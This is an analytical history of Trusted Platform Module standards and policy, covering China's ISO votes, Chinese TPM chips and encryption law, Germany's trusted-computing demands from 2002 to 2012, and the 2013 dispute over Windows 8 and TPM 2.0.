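TPM 1.2 became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009, as the Trusted Computing Group (TCG, 2009) announced that August. It went through a fast procedure in which national standards bodies vote on a finished specification submitted by an outside body. TCG prepared the text and the national bodies approved it, according to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009).

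There seems to be no public record of how China voted in 2009 or why, and the published standard does not list the votes. The approval doesn't show how China voted, because a Chinese "no" would not have stopped it. A draft can pass if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A "no" would have made sense, because the TCM was about a year and a half old by then and TPM 1.2 did not support its algorithms. But Lenovo and Sinosun were selling chips that followed the standard, which was a reason to vote "yes".

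Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists China and Russia among the 23 countries that voted for TPM 2.0. Germany is not on the list. DIN (2014), the German standards institute, had asked for the draft's withdrawal, partly because the owner would not fully control the TPM. China voted for the same text, so it evidently did not consider this problem serious enough to vote against it.

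China does not seem to have published its reasons for voting yes either. The most obvious reason is that TPM 2.0 had identifiers for SM2, SM3 and SM4, which TPM 1.2 lacked. A country that suspected American elliptic curves could now use its own and still follow an international standard. Chinese companies also had a larger role in the consortium. In December 2009 the Trusted Computing Group launched a forum for Greater China at an event in Beijing (Trusted Computing Group, 2009), and it later added Huawei to a board on which Lenovo already sat.

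But voting "yes" also committed China to little. An ISO standard does not oblige anyone to buy a product, and Chinese regulators could still decide which chips to license. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) treated the result as a landmark that would encourage worldwide use. China probably took it to mean only that TPM 2.0 was an acceptable design for somebody to build.

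The regulator had earlier been flexible about algorithms when it could inspect the product. In May 2008 Qiang Zhijun, a director at the encryption regulator, told US officials that suppliers of secure databases, operating systems, routers and smartcard systems could use foreign algorithms if these were public and passed its tests. Embassy Beijing reported that the tests included a review of the source code in the regulator's own laboratories. This is indirect evidence, because TPMs were not among the four product types, but it suggests that the regulator decided separately whether to accept an algorithm and whether to take a supplier's word.

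Another vote may soon follow the one in 2015. DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026) lists a September 2026 draft meant to replace the first part of the 2015 edition.

### Chinese companies that make TPM 2.0 chips

TCG has given TPM vendor identifiers to several Chinese companies, including Nationz, Sinosun, Lenovo and Rockchip. An identifier only lets software recognise a company's TPMs, so having one does not show that the company sells any. The evidence of sales is best for Nationz, a chip company in Shenzhen. Its NS350 is a discrete TPM 2.0 chip, which NSING Technologies in Singapore sells abroad.

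Software can use the NS350 like other TPMs. In *wolfTPM supports NSING Technologies NS350*, wolfSSL reports that wolfTPM, an open-source TPM 2.0 software package, works with this chip and with an older one, the Z32H330TC. This is a vendor's claim, but anyone with the chip could easily check it.

ANSSI (2024), the French government's cybersecurity agency, certified the chip in October 2024. A French laboratory run by Thales and the space agency CNES evaluated it under the Common Criteria, an international scheme with seven levels of assurance. The NS350 reached level 4 with some additions. At this level, evaluators examine the design and some of the source code. ANSSI (2025) reissued the certificate in March 2025, and it is valid until October 2029.

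ANSSI found that some of the chip's cryptography did not follow the French rules, but the evaluators found no weakness that an attacker of the strength assumed in the evaluation could exploit. The agency adds that a certificate is not a recommendation and does not guarantee that a product is free of exploitable flaws. European countries in a mutual recognition agreement accept the result in full, while the wider international agreement covers it only up to level 2. If the US government wanted level 4 assurance, it would have to do more work itself or trust the French evaluation.

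NSING is also seeking American approval. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* (2026) shows two other firmware versions of the NS350 on the US list of cryptographic products under test in April 2026. A listing only means that testing is under way.

The version that France certified does not seem to contain the Chinese algorithms. *Security Target for Trusted Platform Module 2.0 NS350 v30* (Liu and Jia, 2024) lists its cryptographic functions as RSA, AES, the SHA family and two NIST curves. A Chinese company therefore built this chip with American and other international algorithms, and judging by China's certification catalogue, it would not qualify for certification in China. Nationz may well sell other versions with SM2, SM3 and SM4.

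At least one domestic product uses the chip. The Shanghai company Zhaoxin has announced a new server processor, the KH-50000, that comes with the NS350 as its trusted computing solution, according to the headline of a post by the reseller AMEYA360, *搭载国民技术可信计算方案NS350的兆芯新款服务器CPU KH-50000发布*. This is a more complete domestic combination than Great Wall's computer of 2007, and it uses a TPM rather than a TCM. The headline does not include the NS350's firmware version or algorithms.

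### What Chinese law allows now

In 2017, China repealed its old rules on selling and using encryption products. The Cryptography Law, which took effect on 1 January 2020, narrowed the controls on foreign encryption. Under Article 28, importers need a licence only for commercial encryption that provides encryption protection and may affect national security or the public interest, and the government must publish a list of these products.

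The import list of December 2020 has four entries, according to Inside Privacy: encrypted phones, encrypted fax machines, cryptographic machines (including cards), and hardware for encrypted private networks. It does not mention TPMs. Someone could argue that a TPM is a cryptographic machine, and the old rules had a similar ambiguity. But the export list that the government published on the same day names security chips and cryptographic cards separately. This suggests that officials would have named chips in the import list if they had wanted to control them, so a foreign TPM probably needs no import licence.

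Article 28 also exempts the encryption in mass-market consumer products from import licences and export controls. The TPM in an ordinary laptop would therefore be exempt even if the import list covered security chips. A server in a government data centre is not a consumer product, so its TPM would avoid the import licence only if the short import list left it out.

Under China's export list, a security chip, including a TPM, needs an export licence if it meets the list's technical criteria and isn't covered by the mass-market exemption. The exporter also has to describe the end user and the purpose. A foreign operator that relied on such chips would therefore need the Chinese government to keep approving exports.

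The State Council's revised regulations, in force since 1 July 2023, extend the new approach to the rest of a product's life. Certification is voluntary for most commercial encryption products, and foreign-invested companies are supposed to get equal treatment. But where the law requires critical infrastructure to use encryption, operators must use certified products with algorithms that the national encryption authority has reviewed.

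These rules turn the 2007 ban into something more like a divided market. An ordinary company or household can probably buy a foreign TPM, while a power grid or a large bank may have to choose one with Chinese approval. An international certificate is not enough for the second group. Nine ministries and agencies also agreed rules in March 2008 that limited government purchases of products with encryption for national security uses to an approved catalogue, so a chip outside the catalogue could be legal to import but impossible to sell to the government for those uses.

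### Servers and Windows PCs

Companies remain cautious, as server makers' instructions show. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* says the company does not support the server's built-in TPM for customers in mainland China, but lets them install either a TCM or a TPM on a small plug-in card.

This suggests that TPMs are not simply banned, but that they still need special treatment in this market. A plug-in card lets Lenovo sell the same server everywhere and choose the security chip later. Lenovo gives no legal reason for the arrangement and does not identify the maker of the TPM card. The card could well be Chinese, and Lenovo's offer would then be consistent even with the regulator's old insistence on domestic suppliers.

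Dell also has special TPMs for China. Its support article *PowerEdge* tells customers whose Chinese TPM lacks a function they need that they can use a standard TPM "if allowed by Chinese law". Dell last updated the article in August 2025, more than five years after the Cryptography Law took effect. A company with thousands of Chinese customers would presumably have given a clearer answer if the law were simple for every buyer, though Dell may just be avoiding giving legal advice.

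PCs are a different case because Windows 11, which came out in 2021, requires TPM 2.0. With Microsoft's approval, however, PC makers can leave TPM support disabled on special-purpose commercial systems, custom orders and machines with a customer's own system image. When Microsoft published its requirements, journalists connected this exception with China and Russia, although Microsoft named no country in the text. The exception lets manufacturers supply customers that cannot use a TPM, but the requirement still applies to ordinary PCs sold in China.

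A PC maker can meet the requirement with a separate Chinese chip such as the NS350, or by switching on the firmware TPM in an Intel or AMD processor. The firmware TPM is cheaper because the PC needs a processor anyway. It would have been very hard to reconcile with the 2007 rules, because the processor's American maker also makes the TPM. Under the current rules, it seems lawful in a consumer laptop. If so, China's retreat from the import controls has let more foreign roots of trust into the country than its vote at ISO could have.

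In 2017 Microsoft announced an edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government that would let officials use their own encryption algorithms. Like algorithm agility in the TPM, this gave the government control over the algorithms, but Microsoft still wrote the operating system.

### Who certifies the key

TCG and China each made concessions. TCG added the Chinese algorithms to its list, and its *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0 Level 0* (2024), which sets rules for endorsement certificates, includes a template for an endorsement key on the SM2 curve. China voted for TPM 2.0, brought its own module's commands close to TCG's, and dropped most import controls. But TCG did not require any manufacturer to offer the Chinese algorithms, and China kept the TCM and its right to decide which chips may go into its most sensitive systems.

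The manufacturer, Nationz, also still vouches for the chip. It makes five endorsement keys inside each NS350, three for RSA and two for NIST curves. According to Liu and Jia, the vendor controls both the server that then generates the certificates and the intermediate keys that sign them. France has approved the chip, but a relying party in Paris that accepts a report from an NS350 must still trust that Nationz has not certified a fake.

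The NS350 is a Chinese chip made partly in Taiwan. Nationz develops it in Shenzhen, but the silicon comes from Tainan, in Taiwan, and the keys and certificates go into the chips at sites in Chungli, also in Taiwan, and Suzhou, in mainland China. A government that wanted to be sure of the endorsement keys would need to examine all of these steps, and a certificate that names a single company does not show which site handled a particular chip.

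One of Dell's Chinese TPMs, a Nationz part for older servers, has no endorsement certificates. VMware's ESXi, which runs virtual machines on a server, needs such a certificate to establish trust in an individual machine, so it does not enable its TPM-based encryption with this part, even though the chip supports TPM commands. Dell reports that some later Chinese parts do work, so the problem is not inherent to Chinese TPMs.

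Using Chinese algorithms would not remove the need for this trust. An American company could, in principle, sell a TPM with an SM2 endorsement key. A Chinese buyer could then check every signature with SM2 and SM3, but would still depend on the American company's certificate.

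## Germany's conditions for trusted computing, 2002 to 2012

Germany allowed foreign TPMs but argued about the terms. On 1 August 2002, its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) set up a group of 17 people to follow the TPM and a Microsoft project called Palladium, and to test the first computers with the chip. This was almost four years before HP and Dell had trouble in China, and eleven years before German experts objected to Windows 8.

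Palladium was Microsoft's plan for a protected area inside Windows. Existing programs would run as before, but programs written for Palladium would run under a separate, small security kernel, where other software could not interfere with them. Outside parties could use the TPM to verify which program was running. A film company could then send a film only to a player that enforced its copying rules and that the PC's owner could not alter. By April 2003 Microsoft had renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), which Microsoft (2003) described as new security technology for Windows.

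### The answer to parliament in April 2003

In early 2003 the opposition Christian Democrats asked the government 26 questions about the TPM and Palladium. The government's replies are in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (2003), a parliamentary paper dated 7 April.

One question was whether Palladium would stay compatible with the federal administration's open-source computers. The government replied that the administration could use Palladium only if it had complete control over all the planned security mechanisms and interfaces. In particular, it would have to verify the software needed to use Palladium's functions. The government did not explain what verification involved, but it would probably have meant reading Microsoft's source code and checking that the delivered program was built from that code, since tests alone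 rarely reveal a hidden function.

The government was less worried about the TPM itself. IBM already sold notebooks with it, and the BSI thought the chip mainly protected the device. Palladium would have required much bigger hardware changes and managed rights and keys in a fundamentally different way. Microsoft had presented only concepts for Palladium, and the BSI could not yet tell what permissions administrators and ordinary users would get.

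Other replies concerned everyone's computers. The government said that, depending on how the companies built the system, it shared data protection experts' fear that users would lose sole control over their own machines. It added that an outside body that set the rules for handling documents might be able to censor them, so hardware and software should leave complete control to the user alone.

The last question was whether foreign companies might gain significant control over the systems and data of German firms and authorities. The government saw no factual basis for this fear. It added that US companies dominated the consortium behind the TPM and that few German companies belonged to it. The government said it would keep watching the issue.

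This relaxed response was compatible with the government's demand for complete control. The government was worried about any outsider having control, and a German certification body could have misused Palladium as easily as an American company. It also had very little evidence to go on. "No factual ground" in April 2003 meant that the BSI had found nothing in an unfinished design, which is much weaker than finding the design safe. The government never had to apply its condition, because Microsoft did not release Palladium in the planned form.

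### Competition and free software

Much of the German debate was about markets. The government thought that programs for the new PCs might need a paid licence, which would keep small software companies out. It also expected computers and software to become more expensive. But the federal cartel office had received no complaints, and the government said only that the companies had to comply with competition law.

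Certification posed a particular problem for free software, which anyone may change. If computers or services accepted only certified software, every modified version would need a new certificate, and volunteers would depend on whoever issued the certificates. The government also saw a danger to the exchange of documents, presumably because a certified program could prevent other programs from opening its files.

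Critics outside the government went further. The German insurers' association published a paper calling trusted computing a threat to its industry, and the TCG replied (Bechtold 2004, *TCG German Insurance Industry*). At a symposium in Berlin on 3 July 2003, a speaker from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demanded that users have full control over every key stored in the chip. Müller-Maguhn (2003) argued in *Sicherheitstechnische Forderungen an TCG und Palladium* that whoever controls the keys may end up controlling the computer.

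The government then turned its concerns into a list of demands to the TCG and Microsoft. Stanford CIS's *German Government* (2003) dates the list to 2003, but the 2008 study by WIK dates it to September 2004. Xin's *Trusted Computing Group (TCG) Teil 1*, a set of student slides, reports that the BSI, the data protection commissioner and two ministries drafted it at the end of 2003. An English version was available by May 2004, so the September date may belong to a later version.

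The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold went through the list on the blog of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS (2004)). The main demands were:

- Owners should be able to move all the keys they need for their software, data and online services to another computer.
- The chip should generate its non-exportable keys itself, including the endorsement key, so that nobody else ever has a copy.
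- There should be a way to switch the TPM off in hardware.
- Certification authorities should compete with each other under government supervision, and should not be able to link a user's different attestation keys.
- A TPM should be able to prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is.
- Non-commercial open-source projects should pay no licence fees and have free membership of the TCG.
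- Nobody should use trusted computing to keep competitors out of a market.

According to Bechtold, version 1.2 of the TPM standard already partly met two of these demands, for generating keys on the chip and for proving that a TPM is genuine without identifying it. That version came out in 2003, before the list was finished, so the list can't have prompted these features, although the German hearings that year may have influenced them. In 2005 a TCG committee published principles for the design and use of TPMs. Stanford CIS (2005) praised them as fairly balanced but warned that some of the proposed solutions would ultimately not prevent the problems.

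### Control without false reports

The government did not adopt some critics' demand for an "owner override". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, had proposed this feature, which would let a computer's owner tell the TPM to sign a report of the owner's choosing instead of a true one. A film company could then not use attestation to dictate what software people ran, because it could not tell true reports from false ones. Owners would still get true reports about their own machines.

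But the override would make attestation useless between parties who distrust each other. A company could not rely on a report from a supplier's computer if the supplier could choose the report's contents. Bechtold was glad that the government had not endorsed the idea.

Around the same time, four German researchers, including Günnewig and Rannenberg, suggested a compromise in *Trusted Computing Platforms*. In TPM 1.2 and its predecessor, a storage root key protects the owner's other keys, and not even the owner can read it. This makes it harder to move protected data to a new computer and lets other companies keep data on the machine that the owner can't read. Under the proposal, the owner could choose whether to have access to this key. The computer's report would include that choice, so a film company could refuse machines whose owners had taken the key out.

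Under this proposal, owners could do what they liked with their computers but could not hide what they had done. So a state can ask for substantial owner control without giving up reliable attestation, as long as it does not also ask that owners be allowed to send false reports.

### A German company on the TCG's board

Günnewig and colleagues also warned that staying away from the TCG because Americans dominated it would probably harm the German security industry more than the TCG. Some Germans compared trusted computing with key escrow, a 1990s US initiative to give the authorities access to copies of people's encryption keys. The researchers rejected the comparison because key escrow had offered users nothing, whereas insecure PCs were a real problem that many people would pay to solve.

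They also doubted that a national government could do much, because it had little power over companies based elsewhere and import rules would lag behind the technology. China's later ban suggests that they underestimated import rules a little, at least for a country with a large market and domestic chips ready to replace foreign ones.

At the time, the TCG had only two German members, the chip maker Infineon and the security company Utimaco. Infineon became one of the "promoters", the small group of companies that steer the TCG, and had a seat on the board from November 2005. In its white paper *Technology, Implementation and Application of the Trusted Computing Group Standard (TCG)* (Brandl and Rosteck, 2004), Infineon acknowledged the "fears and misgivings" about the technology it was selling.

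By November 2007 the TCG had eight German members and 89 American ones, according to WIK. Seven of the nine promoters in WIK's count were American, and the TCG made decisions by a two-thirds majority. If each promoter had one vote, the Americans could outvote the other two, Infineon and Lenovo, whenever they agreed among themselves. But WIK points out that large companies in the TCG often had conflicting interests. The BSI also took part in the TCG's work, which WIK saw as some guarantee that German firms and independent developers would learn what the TCG was doing.

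Germany also had its own supplier, Infineon. A German authority that distrusted foreign chips could buy a computer with an Infineon TPM, whose endorsement key and certificate came from a company subject to German law. For the TPM itself, this solved much of the problem that China had needed a ban to solve. It is probably one reason the German government said so little about where the chips came from.

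A German chip would not have given anyone in Germany control over Palladium, because Microsoft would still have written the software. It was also an advantage only while the TPM remained a separate chip. WIK called plans to build TPMs into processors and chipsets "problematic", and one of its scenarios for 2013 included a dispute over hidden channels in such processors.

### What WIK found in Germany in 2008

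By the time WIK interviewed more than two dozen experts in 2007, the argument had largely died down. Researchers who had kept their distance from the TCG now accepted its work. They still called trusted computing "Janus-faced", but mostly talked about its opportunities.

WIK's interviewees counted Germany among the leading countries in trusted computing. Between 80 and 150 experts worked on it there, mainly at universities in Dresden, Bochum and Gelsenkirchen and at a Fraunhofer institute in Darmstadt. Some of their work would have made the government's 2003 condition easier to meet. Nobody can realistically verify an operating system with millions of lines of code. The Dresden group was developing a microkernel, a core of little more than 20,000 lines that alone has direct control of the hardware, with Linux or Windows running on top of it. At 100 lines a day, a reviewer would need about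 200 working days to check the microkernel and more than 200 years to check a system with five million lines.

The work also had a national motive. The Dresden researchers argued that it gave German authorities and companies their own expertise to fall back on in an emergency. The European Commission funded a related project, ROBIN, as a counterpart to the proprietary American systems it expected. But none of this work was ready for industrial use.

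German industry showed much less interest. Car makers and their suppliers were the main exception, because they wanted to protect tachographs and electronic parts from tampering. In a 2007 survey by the security magazine *kes*, only 4% of respondents used the TPM in their mobile devices, although nearly all such devices had one. 98% used virus scanners and 40% encrypted files. The respondents were readers of a specialist magazine, so the figure for ordinary companies was probably lower. One expert told WIK that companies had got used to internet threats and would come to accept some losses.

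WIK advised the economics ministry to stay involved but spend carefully. It said German members should keep working in the TCG and influencing its standards. It also said the ministry should commission a report on international developments every year or two, agree a research plan with the universities and industry, and try out the technology in public services. WIK suggested updating the government's 2004 statement too, since hardly any companies seemed to be thinking about the risks to competition.

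WIK suggested that public authorities could require their suppliers to deliver computers with the trusted computing functions switched off. It expected this to have only a limited effect, because the law obliged public buyers to decide mainly on economic grounds, but thought it would send a signal to the market.

The study is less clear about whether Germany should start a competition case against the TCG. In one passage, WIK writes that lower membership fees had reduced discrimination against small companies, which could join the working groups for $16,500 a year. Elsewhere it says the discrimination was continuing and the authorities should open a case without delay. WIK revised the study twice in 2008 and may have updated only some passages.

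### The white paper of 2012

By November 2012 the debate was mainly about Secure Boot, which raised the old question of who decides what software a computer may start. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone may use, study and change, had published an analysis of Secure Boot in June. According to FSFE (2012), the interior ministry released the government's new statement, a white paper on trusted computing and Secure Boot, on 19 November.

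The government set out four principles:

- Owners must have complete control over all the trusted computing security systems in their devices, which means being able to manage and monitor them.
- Owners may hand this control to someone else, but only with "conscious and informed consent".
- Manufacturers must deliver devices with these systems switched off, so that owners have to choose to use them (opt-in).
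- Owners must also be able to switch the systems off later (opt-out), without harming hardware or software that does not use trusted computing.

The government also wanted buyers to know enough about a device's technical features to choose responsibly. FSFE had demanded that sellers explain any restrictions before the purchase.

The government had already demanded full control in 2003 and an off switch soon afterwards, and delivery with the functions switched off resembles WIK's idea for public purchasing. But it now wanted the owner to have control, rather than the user as in 2003. On a home computer, these are usually the same person. On an office computer, the employer can decide, and an employee has no right under these principles to switch anything off.

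Because the principles allow for consent, a company could let Microsoft or a computer maker manage its boot keys, provided it understood what it was giving up. Informed consent is easier for a large organisation with its own security staff than for someone buying a laptop, who may agree just to get it working.

If manufacturers followed the opt-in principle and delivered every PC with Secure Boot off, most PCs would stay without its protection against malicious boot software, because most people never change their firmware settings. In 2003 the government had named protection of the operating system from malware as the main benefit of trusted computing hardware, but in 2012 it evidently thought that the owner's choice mattered more.

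The opt-out principle covers only hardware and software that does not use trusted computing, so a service that relies on attestation could still refuse owners who opt out.

In *German government issues white paper on secure boot*, published on the Linux news site LWN, mkerrisk (2012) described the white paper as essentially a non-binding call to manufacturers, though a significant one because it came from a major national government and might lead to stronger action. The government "emphatically" urged manufacturers to offer customers, including private ones, devices that gave owners full control at all times, but it did not threaten to keep other devices off the market. FSFE's German coordinator, Matthias Kirschner, said that the government now had to apply its position when buying new hardware.

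Manufacturers do not seem to have responded. In July 2013, Kirschner (2013) wrote to the consumer protection minister, Ilse Aigner, that FSFE had so far seen no reaction from manufacturers. FSFE saw no activity in her department either, although all the parties it had surveyed before that year's election agreed that the principles should be put into practice. FSFE was campaigning for these principles and could judge only from outside, so it may have missed private talks. But the TPM 2.0 standard of March 2013 did not follow the opt-out principle, since an owner can switch the TPM off only until the next full restart.

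## The 2013 dispute over Windows 8 and TPM 2.0

On 20 August 2013 the news site Zeit Online reported that the German government was warning people about Windows 8. Its reporter Patrick Beuth had seen internal government documents on trusted computing. According to the article, federal IT experts thought that Windows 8 had a backdoor that nobody could close, and that Microsoft or the US National Security Agency (NSA) might use it to control any computer remotely. The next day the BSI denied that it was warning anyone, and by 28 August Microsoft had obtained a court order against the article.

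The story became less accurate as it spread quickly in English. Wolf Street's *LEAKED* (2013), for example, attributed the documents to the BSI, and Tom's Guide's *Is the National Security Agency using Microsoft's Trusted Computing initiative to spy* described an advisory memo from a government standards board. But the paper that Zeit Online quoted most came from the economics ministry. The ministry's officials, the reporter and the BSI all made different claims, and much of the confusion came from treating these as a single German warning.

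### The economics ministry's papers

The documents do not seem to be public, so the best evidence of what the officials wrote is the article's quotations. The forum user ^rooker saved the first half of the article's original text in *Die Zeit about Windows8*. Most of the quotations in that half come from a ministry paper of early 2012. The officials wrote in that paper that the loss of full sovereignty over information technology meant that "confidentiality" and "integrity" were no longer guaranteed. They concluded that trusted computing "in this form" was unacceptable for the federal administration and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

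Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity means that they cannot alter it unnoticed. The officials seem to have reasoned that an owner can't guarantee either one if someone else has final control over the machine. This holds even if that other party is honest and does not spy.

The officials were open to trusted computing under certain conditions. Zeit Online noted that the BSI recommended it to authorities, companies and private users, but the BSI's conditions included opt-in and opt-out, and the new generation was going to drop both.

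The officials were also judging plans rather than finished products. Windows 8 went on sale in October 2012, and the earliest revision of the TPM 2.0 standard dates from March 2013. The officials probably knew the drafts well, since the BSI took part in the TCG's work, but some details could still have changed.

A second document compared Windows versions. *Win8's Trusted Computing a backdoor for Microsoft to your computer?* (chimpsgotagun, 2013), a security forum post, includes a machine translation of it. In that translation, Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 was apparently considered already unusable, whereas Windows 7 could "be safely operated until 2020", the year Microsoft planned to stop supporting it.

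### What Zeit Online added

Beuth's own explanation of the danger had three parts:

- The TPM would be active from the first time someone switched on the computer, so the owner could no longer choose whether to use it.
- The owner could not fully deactivate it later.
- The operating system would have supreme control over the TPM, which on a Windows PC ultimately meant Microsoft.

This was a fair summary of the technical change. But Beuth also wrote that the TPM and the operating system together determine which software a user may install, and that Microsoft could in theory allow no word processor except its own. A TPM does not block software. Secure Boot does, but only while the computer is starting. Microsoft could block a rival word processor in Windows itself, without using either.

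The link to the NSA was an inference. In the second half of the article, Beuth wrote that after the disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, it took little imagination to see TPM 2.0 and Windows 8 as a backdoor for the agency. At the top of the article, however, the same idea appeared as a warning from government experts. None of the sentences he quoted from the ministry's paper mentions the NSA or a backdoor. The documents may have contained such a sentence elsewhere, but a reporter who had one would surely have quoted it.

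Zeit Online also reported that German officials had tried to influence TPM 2.0 and been "simply rebuffed", while others, such as the NSA, had got what they wanted. It said that at one of the last meetings between the TCG and interested parties, someone had remarked that "the NSA agrees". Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* attributed this account to Zeit Online. *Is Windows 8 a Trojan horse for the NSA?* (2013) traced the remark to the leaked documents and called its implication disturbing, because it suggested that TPM 2.0 was no obstacle to the agency's operations, but acknowledged that the context was unclear. Nobody has identified the speaker or exactly what the NSA was agreeing to.

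There is a more ordinary explanation, because the NSA had publicly argued for the change the Germans disliked. In *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, a white paper on the Trusted Computing Group's website, the agency complained about the opt-in policy the group had recommended in 2005. Several large manufacturers were delivering PCs with the TPM switched off, and others left it in inconsistent states, so application developers could not count on it. The NSA thought this had held back the use of more than 400 million TPMs, and it wanted manufacturers to be free to deliver them ready for use. The white paper is undated but cites a specification from February 2011, so the NSA probably wrote it around the time of the ministry's paper or somewhat earlier.

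Zeit Online was therefore right that the NSA got what it wanted. TPM 2.0 is on by default, as the agency had asked and the German government had not. But a public request for a default setting is weak evidence of a secret way in. The NSA also has the job of protecting US government computers, and a working TPM helps with that. (It isn't proof of innocence either. Two weeks after the article, newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards.)

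Zeit Online originally ran the article under the headline "Federal government warns of Windows 8". The text below it called the system an unacceptable security risk and trusted computing a backdoor for the NSA. Zeit Online later changed the headline to "Federal agencies see risks in the use of Windows 8" and revised the text below it to say only that government experts had seen a security problem for public authorities.

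According to ^rooker, Microsoft forced these changes by suing. By 28 August, Zeit Online had replaced the article with a notice that Microsoft had obtained an interim injunction, which the site was contesting. Matthias Kirschner quoted the notice on an FSFE mailing list (2013). In 2021, the games magazine GameStar wrote that Microsoft had succeeded in court and had the text changed.

The notice did not give the court's reasons, so the injunction is poor evidence about the technology. But the changes removed the claims that Zeit Online would have found hardest to support with its quotations (a warning from the whole government and the NSA backdoor). They kept the officials' concern about public authorities.

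### What the BSI said

The BSI began its statement of 21 August by saying that it was not warning the public, German companies or the federal administration against using Windows 8. It did, however, see "critical aspects" in certain uses of Windows 8 on hardware with a TPM 2.0. The German is clear on the first point, but the machine translation reproduced in *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?* (Trent, 2013) garbled it.

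The BSI then made these claims about the combination:

- It came with a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware, which created new risks, especially for the federal administration and critical infrastructure.
- An unintended mistake by the hardware maker, the operating system's maker or the owner could stop a system from working. In some cases the hardware itself might become permanently unusable.
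- Third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage.
- It could well make some users safer, namely those who could not or did not want to look after their own security and trusted the manufacturer to do it.

The office never mentioned the NSA or a backdoor. It said that complete control over one's technology, including a conscious opt-in and the option to opt out later, was a basic condition for using hardware and operating systems responsibly, and it referred to the government's 2012 white paper. It also wanted users to be free to choose other operating systems and applications, and said it was discussing solutions with the TCG and manufacturers.

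Many journalists treated this as a retraction. The Austrian security team CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2013) repeated the news service Heise's summary that the BSI had no fundamental security objection to Windows 8 and trusted computing. Trent wrote that Windows 8 and a TPM would guarantee a huge security gain with the right settings. The BSI had said only that some users might become safer, provided they trusted the manufacturer.

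But the BSI's statement is closer to the ministry's paper than these summaries suggest. The ministry's officials had called the technology unacceptable for the administration and critical infrastructure. The BSI named the same two groups as especially at risk, made complete control a condition, and said that using Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 reduced control. Strictly speaking, an authority that followed this reasoning should not have used the two together until something changed, though the BSI did not quite say so.

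Bernhard Reiter, whose company sometimes worked for the BSI, made a similar point on the FSFE mailing list. He wrote that pointing out specific risks is also a warning, though a much narrower one than journalists had reported. Kirschner thought the BSI had come under considerable pressure because of the article, which is plausible, but he was guessing from outside. The BSI also had its own reason to object, because the original headline attributed to the government a general warning that the BSI had not issued.

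The statement's main weakness is that it doesn't explain how control would be lost, as NDTV's *Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats, warns German agency* pointed out. It also doesn't explain how a computer could become permanently unusable. The design of a TPM suggests some answers.

Suppose an agency seals the disk keys of 1,000 laptops to the TPM register value that a normal boot produces, and a faulty update then changes an early component of the boot process. The register value changes on every laptop, and the disk keys stay locked. If the agency has stored recovery keys elsewhere, it loses some working days. Otherwise it loses the data, but the laptops still work once someone clears the TPM and reinstalls the system. Losing the hardware permanently would take a worse failure, such as firmware that no longer starts any software and that the owner cannot repair. Secure Boot and the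 firmware pose more of that risk than the TPM does.

Tim Griese, a BSI spokesperson, told a reporter that if such a failure could occur by accident, third parties could also cause it deliberately. This is true in principle, but it doesn't show how difficult that would be. An attacker who wanted to lock those 1,000 laptops would need a way to install the faulty component on all of them, and an attacker with that much access could also erase the disks. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Seeks Calm On German Security Panic Over Windows 8* interpreted the BSI as referring to the exploitation of security flaws in general, which is probably right.

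### The replies from Microsoft and the TCG

Microsoft defended the new default. A spokesperson told Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013) that most users accept default settings, so they would be less secure if they had to enable the TPM themselves. The company called government policies that promoted this result "ill-advised". The *kes* survey of 2007 supports the claim that most users keep the defaults, since hardly any respondents used the TPMs they had, though some may have had no use for one.

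Microsoft also rejected the complaint about control. PC makers could turn off the TPM in machines with x86 processors (the usual type in PCs), so buyers could choose a computer with a disabled TPM if they accepted losing its security features. Users could also clear the TPM and let another operating system take it over. Several systems, including Linux, could use many of its functions at the same time. Microsoft denied ever giving the US government the kind of access that Zeit Online described.

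Even if all this is true, it does not answer the German objection. The government wanted the owner to decide, while Microsoft's answer left the decision to the PC maker. A ministry that buys thousands of computers can require a disabled TPM in its contract, but someone buying a single laptop has to choose from what the shop stocks. Zeit Online had already reported this part of Microsoft's defence, adding that if officials found no suitable and affordable models, they could switch to Linux, as the city of Munich had done.

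The TCG's reply was weaker. A spokesperson said that companies and governments worldwide had contributed to the specifications, that outside bodies had certified some TPMs, and that the specifications did not limit which applications could use a TPM. These points were reasonable, but the spokesperson also said that "opt in and opt out have always been included in the TPM specifications". That claim does not match TPM 2.0, which comes switched on and gives the owner no guaranteed way to switch it off permanently.

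### Rüdiger Weis and where the chips were made

The cryptographer Rüdiger Weis, a professor at the Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, was the main expert behind the backdoor claim. He had followed trusted computing for about a decade. Slides by Weis and Bogk (2004) quote the German government's demand that the security functions sit in a separate chip. The government argued that building them into the processor or chipset would make them opaque and harder to examine.

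Weis told Zeit Online that the TPM and Secure Boot would take away much of users' control over hardware and software. He called the TPM a "dream" for the NSA and argued that at least three levels of the new system were open to attack. His most concrete argument, according to Wolf Street, was that a secret key is generated outside the chip during production and then transferred to it, so someone could copy every key at that point. He thought there might even be legal orders to do this that companies could not disclose.

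He added that the Chinese government could do the same if the chips were made in China. This is a good argument for worrying about the factory, but it fits poorly with the claim that the TPM was the NSA's chip. If the factory can copy keys or alter firmware, the risk depends on who controls the factory, and a US company's name on the standard doesn't give the NSA that control. The NSA would have to worry too, about Chinese-made TPMs in American government computers.

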